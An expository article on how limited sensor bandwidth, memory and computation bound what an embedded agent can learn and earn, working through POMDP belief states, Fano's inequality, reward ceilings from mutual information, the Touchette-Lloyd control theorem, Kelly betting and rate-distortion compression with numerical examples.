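# How Limited Sensors, Memory and Processing Speed Bound What an Embedded Agent Can Learn and Achieve

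## The agent's loop and where its limits lie

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts in and is made of the same finite material. Examples include a warehouse robot, a foraging animal, and a trading program that shares a server with other programs. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its environment and has as much memory and thinking time as its calculations need. An embedded agent has a sensor that passes finitely many bits at each step, a memory that holds finitely many bits, and a processor that takes time to compute. These limits cap the reward the agent can earn and slow its learning. Information theory, control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of learning to act from rewards) provide ways to calculate the size of these effects.

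### Agents outside and inside their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to change. She is smaller than the environment and made of the same pieces, and no screen or controller separates her from it.

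The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains an AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when two such agents share a world, the true environment of each falls outside the class it considers, and any analysis that assumes the class includes the true environment no longer applies.

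An agent inside its world cannot have a separate memory state for every state of that world. Suppose its memory holds B bits and so has 2^B distinguishable states. The world contains that memory and at least one other binary fact, such as whether a door in the next room is open. If every combination can occur, the world has at least 2^(B+1) states, so some memory state must stand for more than one of them. Adding memory does not help, because the added memory is also part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". A sensor is also a physical part with a finite number of distinguishable states, N, so it can pass on at most log₂ N bits per step.

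Demski and Garrabrant point out a gap in this argument. A world can be compressible, so an agent much smaller than its world might store the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions but still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Computation, rather than storage, would then limit the agent.

### The loop

Kaelbling (1989), in *A Formal Framework for Learning in Embedded Systems*, described the embedded agent as a cycle: it receives an input from the world, computes, and generates an output that affects the world. A memory can let each action depend on everything received so far. Drawn once, the cycle runs

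world state → sensor → observation → memory update → action → next world state

and then starts again. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, writes it as four probability rules:

1. The sensor turns the world state w into an observation o, with probability σ(o | w).
2. The memory update combines the old memory state m with the observation into a new memory state m′, with probability q(m′ | m, o).
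3. The policy picks an action a, with probability π(a | m′).
4. The world moves to its next state w′, with probability p(w′ | w, a).

The world fixes σ and p, while design or learning determines q and π. The memory state is everything the agent carries from one step to the next. In general, a policy maps the memory state and the current observation to an action. In Fox's version, the observation enters memory first, so the policy maps the memory state alone to an action.

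The loop can be limited in four places. Sensor bandwidth is the number of bits per step that can pass from the world into the agent. Memory size, written B, is the number of bits the memory state can hold. The memory update rate is how fast memory can change, and it consists of an intake rate (bits per step from new observations) and a retention rate (bits per step carried over from old memory). The processing rate is how much computation the agent can do per unit of world time. This rate matters because bounded agents, according to a definition on the Alignment Forum, act in real time, so the world keeps changing while they deliberate.

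A limit on computation can also limit memory. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that updates a neural network at every step. If the network has N parameters and each stores K nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it can physically hold NK nats. Each parameter also takes computation at every step, so a cap on computation limits the number of parameters and therefore the network's memory. An external store of past data avoids this limit in principle, though searching a bigger store also takes more computation. Kumar and colleagues add that a large trained network typically retains far less than NK nats about its data, because much of its capacity serves only to make training work.

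The drawing still partly describes an agent like Alexei, because it puts a clear boundary between agent and world. Demski and Garrabrant say Emmy has no such boundary. The drawing represents her finiteness but leaves out her self-reference, which requires other formal models.

### Measuring what gets through

In a small problem from Kaelbling et al. (1998), an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the agent's score, and opening the tiger's door subtracts 100. The agent can also listen, which subtracts 1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

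Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, its position has an entropy of 1 bit. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. *Entropy and Data Compression* (University of Illinois, 2025) gives an example with four symbols of probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Code words of one, two, three and three bits average 1.75 bits per symbol, which equals the entropy, while a fixed-length code needs 2 bits. *Source Coding and Lossless Compression* (Chandak, 2026) explains that no lossless code for independent, identically distributed symbols can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy, and that coding symbols in long blocks comes arbitrarily close to it.

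The mutual information between X and Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. After one listen the agent still has 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the tiger, so listening provided 0.39 bits. If listening were right only 65% of the time, it would provide 0.07 bits. Some information is available only from a combination of observations. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) gives an example with two independent fair bits, X and Y, and a third bit, Z, that is 1 exactly when they differ. Y and Z each reveal nothing about X on their own, but together they determine it. An agent that sees Z today and Y tomorrow therefore learns X only if it remembers Z.

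The data processing inequality applies to the later steps of the loop. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose the agent writes what it heard into a faulty memory that flips the bit one time in ten. The stored bit then matches the tiger's side 78% of the time and carries 0.24 bits of information about it, down from 0.39. No later computation on the stored bit can recover the difference.

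Fano's inequality turns missing bits into mistakes. Let an agent guess X, which has k possible values, from data Y, and let e be its probability of error. Then

H₂(e) + e log₂(k − 1) ≥ H(X|Y),

where H₂(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With two doors and 0.61 bits still missing, e is at least 0.15, which is exactly the error rate of an agent that believes its ears. With a prize in one of 16 equally likely boxes and 1 bit of information about which, 3 bits remain missing and e is at least 0.51. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest and arguably still the most versatile tool for proving that no algorithm can do better than some level.

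### POMDPs and the belief state

The tiger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models acting in a world whose state the agent sees only through a noisy sensor. A POMDP consists of sets of world states, actions and observations, the rules p and σ of the loop, and a reward r(w, a). It does not specify the agent's memory. The value of a policy is the expected total reward it earns. A common version multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that an endless sum stays finite. Fox interprets this as a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.99 it lasts about a hundred steps on average. Other results use the long-run average reward per step instead.

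A belief state b is the probability distribution over world states given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(w′) = σ(o | w′) Σ p(w′ | w, a) b(w) / c,

where the sum runs over the old states w, and c makes the new probabilities add to 1. Kaelbling et al. illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. The goal is the third cell, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a blocked move leaves the agent in place. An agent that starts with probability 1/3 on each non-goal cell, moves east and does not see the goal has beliefs of 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 for cells one, two and four. After a second such move they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. It has learned a good deal about its position from two observations of nothing in particular.

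The belief state is sufficient, meaning that given the current belief, no further detail of the past improves the agent's estimate of the present state. The best policy that reads only the belief therefore earns as much as the best policy that reads the entire history. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state that any memory state has this property if it predicts both the expected reward of each action and its own next value as accurately as the full history does. The belief state meets both conditions, but a window of the last few observations generally does not.

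Keeping a sufficient summary of the history can take a lot of memory. With two possible observations there are more than a billion histories of 30 steps, and in the worst case each leads to a different belief, though usually many lead to the same one. In the tiger problem the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on the left than on the right, but that difference can be any whole number if the agent keeps listening. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about a running average of coin flips. After a thousand flips the number of heads can take 1,001 values, which needs about 10 bits, and after a million flips it needs about 20. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) note in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* that computing the exact belief may take memory that grows to infinity.

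An agent can act well with much less memory than it needs to track its belief. Kaelbling et al. found that the optimal tiger policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the door on the side with fewer reports. Starting from even odds, a finite-state controller (an agent with a fixed, finite number of memory states) needs only five states, one for each difference from −2 to 2. A less accurate sensor requires more memory. When listening is right 65% of the time, the difference has to reach five, so the controller needs eleven states. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that for every finite POMDP and every margin ε > 0, some controller with finite memory comes within ε of the best long-run average reward. No general formula can give the memory size needed, because a computer could then try every controller up to that size and so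 approximate the best reward, a problem known to be undecidable.

The belief update uses p and σ, so an agent that does not yet know how its world works cannot perform it, as Sinha and Mahajan stress. Even with a known model, the update can be too demanding for a robot's hardware.

### Three ways to state a limit

"One bit per step" can mean three things, and the 16 boxes show how far apart they are.

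A channel's limit can be a hard cap on the number of different symbols it can carry. A one-bit channel then delivers one of two messages, so the agent chooses between at most two guesses. If the prize is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, the agent finds it at most 2 times in 16, or 12.5%.

The limit can also be a cap on average mutual information. Suppose a signal points to the right box 48.8% of the time and otherwise points to one of the other 15 at random. It carries 1 bit on average, and an agent that follows it succeeds 48.8% of the time, nearly four times as often as under a hard cap of 1 bit. The hard cap rules out this signal because it needs 16 symbols. A channel with 2^B symbols never carries more than B bits of mutual information, so an upper bound on reward proved for the average cap also holds under the hard cap. However, a reward reachable under the average cap may be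 unreachable under the hard one.

The average cap becomes a good approximation to the hard cap when the agent can handle many cases together. An agent with four sets of boxes and four bits to divide among them can use all four bits to find the right box in the first set and guess in the other three, which raises its average success rate to 29.7%. As the batch grows, the best achievable rate approaches 48.8%. An agent that must open a box before the next set arrives cannot pool its bits like this. Fox raises this objection to applying classical coding theory to agents, which take in one observation and produce one action per step. But a single observation in a rich world may be complex enough to count as a block by itself, and a designer can sometimes match the internal channel to the source so well that coding in blocks brings no gain.

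The approximation is easier to defend for memory. Kumar and colleagues use entropy to approximate the storage an agent's memory state takes up. They argue that if the state were written out as a long text, then under suitable technical conditions the best code length per character would almost always be close to the average. They think this is plausible for an agent whose knowledge takes a trillion words to describe. The approximation fails for the tiger controller, whose five memory states need three bits of storage no matter how rarely some of them occur.

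The third form is a price per bit. The agent may use as much information as it likes but pays for it, and it minimises

expected cost + (1/β) × mutual information,

where 1/β is the price. If the right box is worth four times the price of a bit, the best agent buys 1.11 bits and succeeds 52% of the time. At eight times the price it buys 3.48 bits and succeeds 94% of the time. A price suits an agent that can spend more energy or attention when the stakes rise. It suits a fixed sensor or register less well, since nothing stops the agent from buying more than the hardware could carry.

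A penalty per bit is mathematically convenient because, in a one-shot problem like the boxes, each cap on average information corresponds to some penalty. That correspondence can break down in the full loop. Fox shows that choosing the memory rule and the policy together is a highly non-convex problem, because information is useful only if memory keeps it and the policy uses it. If the curve of reward against bits bends upward, a slight fall in the penalty can make the best agent jump from using almost no information to using a lot, and no penalty corresponds to the caps in between.

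## How much reward a sensor's information can support

An agent that ignores its sensors can still earn some reward. If a prize lies behind one of four equally likely doors, an agent that opens a door at random finds it a quarter of the time. The best expected reward an agent can get without using its sensors is called the open-loop reward. Good sensor readings can raise the reward above this level. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derived an upper bound on reward that depends on the open-loop reward and the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the state of the world. No policy can exceed this bound, however much computation it uses.

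### The ceiling for a single decision

Suppose the agent makes one decision and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the open-loop reward q, which is the largest value of Σ p(w) r(w, a) over all actions a.
2. Find I, the mutual information between the observation and the world state, in bits.
3. Measure how far a reward p lies from q with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q.
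4. Find the largest p for which D(p‖q) ≤ I. This step inverts the divergence, and the resulting p is the ceiling.

Majumdar and colleagues call the ceiling the task-relevant information potential, or TRIP. Despite the name, it is a level of reward, not a number of bits.

The bound can be proved by comparing the normal situation with one in which the agent's sensor is connected to a separate copy of the world. The readings then look normal but are unrelated to the state the agent faces, so the agent earns at most q. The mutual information I equals the divergence between the normal situation and the disconnected one. By a version of the data processing inequality, anything computed from the state and the reading has a divergence of at most I bits between the two situations. The reward is computed from the state and the reading, so D(p‖q) cannot exceed I. The argument doesn't require the data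 to come from a sensor, so it also applies to what an agent remembers.

When the task is to guess one of several equally likely states, the ceiling matches the one from Fano's inequality. With 16 boxes and 1 bit, it is again 48.8%. The new result also covers unequal probabilities and rewards other than right or wrong. Earlier generalisations of Fano's inequality did this too, but they replaced the exact inverse with a simpler formula, and Majumdar and colleagues show that their own bound is always at least as tight. Simplifying can make a bound much looser. For example, a common short form of Fano's inequality limits the success rate to (I + 1)/log₂ k for k equally likely options. With four doors and 1 bit, that limit is 100%, so it does not restrict the success rate at all.

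### Four doors and three one-bit sensors

Each of these sensors carries exactly 1 bit about the four doors:

- A half sensor shows whether the prize is in the left pair of doors or the right pair. The agent guesses within the pair and succeeds with probability 0.50.
- An intermittent sensor shows the exact door half the time and otherwise shows only that it has failed. It provides 2 bits half the time. The agent succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625.
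- A noisy sensor points to the right door 81% of the time and to each wrong door about 6% of the time. The agent follows it and succeeds with probability 0.81.

With q = 0.25 and I = 1, the ceiling is also 0.81, so the noisy sensor meets it and the other two fall short. The half sensor uses its bit to rule out two doors completely, but the agent can open only one door, so it would gain more from a higher probability on its best guess. The intermittent sensor uses its information to provide certainty, which takes a lot of information. The first tenth of a bit can raise the success rate from 0.25 to 0.42, and the whole first bit can raise it to 0.81. The second bit can add only the remaining 0.19.

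A sensor that carries fewer bits can therefore be the better one. A noisy sensor that is right 65% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, carries only 0.51 bits, but its success rate of 0.65 beats the intermittent sensor's 0.625. A bit can also add no reward, as when a sensor reports which of two colours the building is and the colour is unrelated to the prize. The agent still succeeds a quarter of the time. If the description of the world state includes the colour, the ceiling remains at 0.81, because I includes every bit about the state, relevant or not. If the description omits the colour, I falls to 0 and the ceiling falls to 0.25. The number of bits limits the reward from above, but the reward also depends on what the bits are about and how the sensor distributes its errors.

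### Several decisions

For a task of T steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the one-step ceiling at each step, working backwards from the last. For each possible sequence of earlier actions, they calculate which states the world would be in if the agent had taken those actions blindly, and how much one reading would reveal about them. They then add the reward from the best blind action at that step to the ceiling already found for the later steps, and divide by the number of steps left so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Inverting the divergence gives the ceiling from that step onwards.

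Repetition makes the bound looser. If the agent plays the four-door game twice with the noisy sensor, and the prize moves at random between rounds, it can expect to earn 1.62 in total. The ceiling for the second round is 0.81. For the first round, a blind guess plus that ceiling comes to 1.06, or 0.53 per step, and 1 bit is enough to raise 0.53 to 1. The bound on the total is therefore 2, the most any agent could earn. It is this loose because the method lets the first reading improve the total for both rounds, although that reading contains no information about the second prize. To tighten the bound, Majumdar and colleagues also compute it for shorter horizons and add a reward of 1 for each step they leave out. In this game, that lowers the bound to 1.81.

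The method also has to go through every sequence of actions. Two actions over five steps give 31 sequences, counting the empty one, while ten actions over ten steps give more than a billion. Majumdar and colleagues name long horizons and continuous actions as the main unsolved problems.

### Bounds against achieved rewards

In the lava problem, one of three tasks used to test the bound, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, with the goal in the third and lava in the fifth. It starts in any cell except the lava and collects reward for five steps. Each step earns 1 in the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. The open-loop reward is high, at 3.425, because moving left, right and right again reaches the goal from every starting cell. A robot that always knew its position would earn 4.1. For a sensor that gives no information, the method returned a bound of 3.5. For more accurate sensors,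 the bound stayed fairly close to the true optimum. A standard POMDP solver took about 20 seconds to compute the optimum for each noise level, while the bound took about 0.2 seconds.

The proof allows a family of divergences, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, each with its own measure of information. In the lava problem, a different divergence from this family gave a tighter bound for inaccurate sensors than for accurate ones. All the bounds are valid, so one can compute several and keep the lowest.

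In the second task, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball. The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so no plan works well without sensing. Majumdar and colleagues tested a controller that estimates the ball's state and plans ahead. With a noiseless sensor, it earned more reward than the ceiling for a sensor at their reference noise level. No algorithm using the noisier sensor could therefore match the reward this controller earned with the noiseless one on this task.

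In the third task, which is closer to practical robotics, a robot faces six randomly placed obstacles, takes one reading from a depth sensor and chooses one of ten paths. Its reward is the probability of avoiding a collision. For a sensor that measures distance along 5 rays, the ceiling was 0.79. Majumdar and colleagues estimated this ceiling from random samples, so it holds with 95% confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor reached about 0.86. A designer who needs 0.85 could conclude, without training anything, that the 5-ray sensor is inadequate. That conclusion depends on an accurate noise model, because the method takes the sensor's error probabilities as given.

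### When good control leaves less to observe

The multi-step bound measures how much information a reading would carry if the agent had been acting without sensor readings. The world would then vary widely, so a reading appears to carry a lot of information. A good agent keeps the world near the states it wants, which leaves less to learn from each reading. If a position varies with a standard deviation of 10 and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1, a reading carries 3.3 bits (for normal distributions). If the agent holds the position to a standard deviation of 1, the same sensor provides only half a bit. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, point out that this older bound is therefore worst where feedback helps most.

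Their replacement works with costs instead of rewards, and so gives a floor where the older bound gives a ceiling. It uses the price per bit, 1/β. The Gibbs variational principle, a result from statistical mechanics, shows that an agent's cost plus its information bill is at least

F = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β × cost)],

where the average is over a world in which the sensor readings have no connection to the state. Physicists call F the free energy. Subtracting the bill leaves a floor on the cost alone, F − I/β, with I in nats. Pacelli and Theodorou take the blind action sequence with the lowest free energy plus control effort, and then choose the β that gives the highest floor. The method allows unbounded costs and continuous actions, which the older one does not, and they show that the older bound is a special case.

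The remaining difficulty is that I depends on how well the agent performs. Pacelli and Theodorou turn this dependence into an equation. An agent whose cost is at most J must keep the state concentrated, which limits the information its sensor can provide. That limit implies a lower bound on cost, Φ(J). A lower J means less information and so a higher bound, which makes a very low J impossible because it would be below its own bound. J equals Φ(J) at exactly one value, and no agent can have a lower cost than that. Bisection finds this value numerically.

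One test used a one-dimensional system with a known optimum. The new lower bound on cost was more than half the optimal cost when the sensor noise was about 2, and more than 80% of it when the noise was about 10. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the bound is tightest when the sensor hardly matters. Without any control, the state in this system has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so noise of 10 is far larger than the state's own variation. The standard formulas for such systems imply that a controller with no sensor would have a cost only about 1% above the optimum at noise 10, and about 18% above it at noise 2.

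In the second test, a simulated car had to follow a figure-eight while sensing its position but not its heading. At low sensor noise, the new lower bound was about 10% of a conventional controller's cost, so the lowest achievable cost could be anywhere from about 10% to 100% of that controller's. The version that measured information under blind steering gave a negative lower bound, which is useless because the cost cannot be negative.

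### Entropy instead of reward

An older theorem measures success by how predictable the agent makes the world. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit a controller gathers can lower a system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what is possible without information. Let X be the state before the action, X′ the state after it, and C the action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

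where ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that any blind action can achieve.

Touchette and Lloyd prove the theorem in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* by considering each action separately. Across the occasions when the agent chooses a given action c, it behaves like a blind agent that always does c, but with a narrower range of starting states. It can therefore remove at most ΔH_open of uncertainty on those occasions. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open. Not knowing which action the agent took cannot reduce uncertainty about the outcome, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and the theorem follows.

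The standard example is a single random bit that the agent can either leave alone or flip. An agent that sees the bit can flip every 1 to 0 and remove the full bit of entropy, while a blind agent cannot remove any. If the sensor is right 85% of the time, as listening is in the tiger problem, the agent can remove 0.39 bits. This equals the information the sensor provides, so the agent reaches the bound exactly.

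An agent can also waste information from its sensor. Suppose a position error and the sensor's noise have the same standard deviation, so that a reading carries half a bit about the error. If the agent corrects by the full reading, the sensor's noise becomes the new error, and the entropy of the error stays the same. If it corrects by half the reading, the variance halves and the entropy falls by the full half bit.

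ΔH_open covers every possible starting distribution, not just the one the agent faces. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, shows why this matters with a world whose state is a string of five bits. If the agent guesses the string correctly, the string becomes 00000. If it guesses wrongly, the string is replaced by a random string other than 00000. Suppose only two strings are possible at the start, each with probability ½. An agent that sees which one it is removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind agent guesses wrongly half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48. From the same starting distribution, the agent that observed one bit therefore ends with 3.48 bits less entropy than the blind agent. The theorem still holds, because a blind agent that starts with a known string can keep the entropy at zero, so ΔH_open is 0 and the sighted agent's reduction of 1 bit equals the limit.

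Low entropy does not imply high reward, since a robot that always ends up in the lava also has a certain final state. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) also notes that the theorem covers only a single time step. If a system's entropy grows by itself, the theorem does imply that holding the system steady takes a minimum amount of information per step. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether achieving a given expected utility requires a minimum amount of mutual information. For one decision with bounded rewards, the upper bound on reward from Majumdar and colleagues already implies such a minimum. An agent that earns p where the best blind agent earns q needs at least D(p‖q) bits of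 information.

### A task in which bits fix the value

For a gambler who reinvests all winnings, the amount of information a sensor provides can fully determine its value. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives tips about results over a noisy private wire before betting closes. He measured the growth rate of the gambler's capital in doublings per bet. Suppose the bets are at even money on two equally likely results, and the tips are right 85% of the time. Betting everything each time maximises the expected capital, but gives the gambler a 96% chance of being broke after 20 bets. Betting 70% of the capital each time gives the highest growth rate, 0.39 doublings per bet, which multiplies the capital by about 1.31 per bet in the long run. This growth rate equals the mutual information between tip and result, measured in bits.

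Kelly proved that the tips raise the best growth rate by exactly their mutual information with the results, as long as the track keeps no share of the money. This holds for any number of possible results and even for unfair odds. *Pragmatic Information Rates, Generalizations of the Kelly Criterion, and Financial Market Efficiency* (2009) notes that in more general markets, mutual information is still an upper limit on the gain. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) shows that when races depend on one another, the gain equals the directed information, which counts only what the tips reveal before each bet.

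Suppose the four doors are horses in a race, and a bet on the winner pays four dollars for every dollar staked. A gambler with the half sensor splits the money equally between the two possible winners and doubles it every race. With the intermittent sensor, the gambler quadruples the money in half the races and otherwise bets equally on all four horses, which leaves the money unchanged. This also averages one doubling per race, as does betting with the noisy sensor.

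The three sensors are equally good here because capital multiplies from bet to bet, so its growth rate is an average of logarithms, and information is also measured in logarithms. Kelly described a case where this fails, that of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. With these sensors his dollar would return an average of $2.00, $2.50 and $3.24, in the same proportions as the success rates with the doors.

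### Wentworth's question

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether observing N extra bits lets a system perform at most N extra bits of optimization. In his definition, an agent has a random goal G, independent of its observation O, and uses both to choose an action. The action and O together produce an outcome Y. The amount of optimization is the largest achievable I(G;Y), which is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. The conjecture holds in a simple case where O is a random bit and Y is 1 exactly when a one-bit action differs from O. An agent that can't see O has no control over Y, while one that sees O can set Y as it likes, so observing one bit adds one bit of optimization.

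The conjecture is false in general. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. If the agent enters the right password, its message becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is 0. A blind agent guesses the password with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. An agent that sees the password gets all million bits through, so observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of optimization.

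Even one bit of sensor information can greatly increase how much an agent can convey through its actions. Suppose the action is a 1,000-bit number that takes effect only if it is even when a hidden coin shows heads, or odd when it shows tails. An agent that sees the coin can convey 999 bits, while one that doesn't can convey at most about 500.

The password game is consistent with the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, which limits how much an agent can reduce uncertainty about the final state. For any one goal, a blind agent nearly always produces 0 and a sighted agent always produces its message, so seeing the password barely affects how predictable the outcome is. The counterexample instead increases the number of outcomes the agent can choose among, which the theorem doesn't limit.

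In a modified version of the game, entropy does fall by a million bits. The channel's output starts as a million random bits, which stay as they are unless the agent enters the right password. A sighted agent now removes a million bits of entropy, while a blind one removes almost none. The theorem still holds because ΔH_open includes starting points where the password is already known, and from there a blind agent can also remove a million bits. Under the theorem, those bits are therefore due to how the lock works, not to the observation.

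*Measuring Optimization Power* gives another measure, under which the password's value matches its length. It defines optimization as the logarithm of how unlikely an equally good outcome would be by chance. Suppose the agent wants to deliver one particular message, and a blind agent would deliver it by chance with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Delivering it with certainty then counts as 50 bits. More generally, if an observation can take only 2^B values, a blind agent that guesses the observation and acts on the guess will be right at least once in 2^B tries on average. When rewards cannot be negative, observing therefore multiplies the best reward by at most 2^B.

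Two sensors that provide the same number of bits can support very different rewards. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering the message. If a sensor reveals the first 25 bits of the password, the agent succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. A sensor that reveals the entire password half the time also provides about 25 bits on average, but the agent succeeds half the time. The upper bound on expected reward with 25 bits is 0.52.

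## What perception keeps: compressing input for a task

An agent with a narrow channel does better if it chooses what to send through it. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, gives the fewest bits a compressed copy needs to keep its errors below a given level. Engineers usually measure error by how much the copy differs from the original, as when a compressed photograph loses fine detail. For an agent, the error can instead be the reward it loses by acting on the copy. Economists call this approach rational inattention.

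Compression matters to animals because perception uses energy. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, notes that the eye of a resting fly uses 10% of the fly's energy, and a person's brain uses about 20% of the person's energy. Van Dijk also argues that evolution does not always push the senses towards their physical limits. Although rods in a toad's retina can respond to a single photon, many animals, such as blind cavefish, have lost senses they no longer needed.

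Discarding unimportant information is different from removing redundancy, because a brain can drop what it doesn't need and still store the rest many times over. Horace Barlow once proposed that the brain re-codes its input to remove redundancy, but later gave up the idea, partly because higher brain areas have many more neurons than the sensory pathways that feed them.

### Lost reward as distortion

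Let d(w, a) be the reward an agent loses by taking action a in state w instead of the best action for that state. A code is a rule p(a | w) that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it covers everything between the sensor and the action. The rate-distortion function is the fewest bits needed to keep the average loss at or below a level D:

R(D) = min I(W;A), over all codes with E[d(W,A)] ≤ D.

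By the data processing inequality, any signal between the state and the action must carry at least R(D) bits. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) applies this to neurons that are each either on or off. Since n such neurons carry at most n bits, the agent needs at least R(D) of them. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that R(D) is convex and never rises as D grows, so each further cut in the loss takes at least as many bits as an equal cut before it. If the sensor is noisy, the same method works with the observation in place of the state and the expected loss given that observation in place of the original loss.

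Suppose a robot sorts parcels that are heavy or light and round or square, with all four kinds equally likely. Heavy parcels go left and light ones go right, and each correctly sorted parcel earns 1. A full description of a parcel takes 2 bits, but the task-relevant information is only 1 bit. If D is the fraction of parcels that go the wrong way, then for D up to ½

R(D) = 1 − H₂(D).

A robot can sort 50% of the parcels correctly by guessing. With 0.19 bits per parcel it can reach 75%, with 0.53 bits 90%, and with 1 bit 100%. The first 0.19 bits halve the error rate, while reducing it from 10% to zero takes another 0.47 bits. The robot needs no information about shape at any level of accuracy.

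The robot needs fewer bits when the odds are uneven. If 90% of the parcels are heavy, a robot that sends every parcel left is right 90% of the time with no information about individual parcels, and 0.18 bits per parcel can raise that to 95%. For a continuous quantity, such as a parcel's position on the belt, with a normal distribution of variance σ² and squared error as the loss, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D). Each extra bit therefore halves the typical error, but no finite number of bits removes it completely.

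### Computing the best code

With a price of 1/β per nat in place of a cap, the agent minimises the expected loss plus (1/β) × I(W;A). The best code then has the form

p(a | w) = p(a) exp(−β d(w, a)) / Z(w),

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add to 1. The agent starts from its usual mix of actions and shifts away from those that would lose the most in the present state. When β is 0 it ignores the state, and when β is very large it nearly always takes the best action. The parcel robot sorts 75% correctly when β = ln 3, which is a price of 0.63 units of reward per bit. At half that price it sorts 90% correctly.

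The exponential makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. Marzen and DeDeo point out that mistaking a tiger for a bush harms an animal more than mistaking a bush for a tiger. Suppose the two are equally likely, fleeing from a bush loses 1, and staying near a tiger loses 10. An animal that always flees loses 0.5 on average and needs no information. If each bit counts as much as a loss of 0.69, an animal using the best code flees from 58% of bushes and stays near about one tiger in 80,000. It uses 0.25 bits per encounter and lowers its average loss to 0.29.

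The formula for the best code contains p(a), which itself depends on the code. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, from 1972, finds values that agree with each other:

1. Choose any starting frequencies p(a) that give every action some probability.
2. Use the exponential formula to compute p(a | w) for every state.
3. Average these over the states to get new frequencies, p(a) = Σ p(w) p(a | w).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

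If β = ln 3 and the parcel robot starts by sending 80% of parcels left, the share sent left falls to 75%, 70% and 65% over the first three rounds and approaches 50% with further rounds. Each value of β gives one point on the curve R(D).

When the losses are fixed, the problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at an inferior code. Marzen and DeDeo conclude that simple hill-climbing, by learning or by natural selection, could also find efficient codes. In the full loop the losses aren't fixed, because an action's loss depends on what the agent does afterwards. Fox treats each step as a rate-distortion problem in which the distortion is the expected future loss. A forward pass calculates how often each observation occurs, and a backward pass calculates the future loss from each action. Each pass depends on the other's result. Fox found that near some values of the parameter that trades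 rate against distortion, the calculation can oscillate, and the best policy is then one that changes periodically.

### Information that predicts but does not pay

An agent may need to compress its input before it knows the rewards. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, replaces reward with prediction. It compresses an observation X into a summary T that remains informative about some other quantity Y, by minimising

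I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the size of the summary, and the second is how much information it contains about Y. The designer only has to choose Y and doesn't need to specify a loss function. Marzen and DeDeo contrast this with their own approach, in which penalties in the environment determine what the summary keeps.

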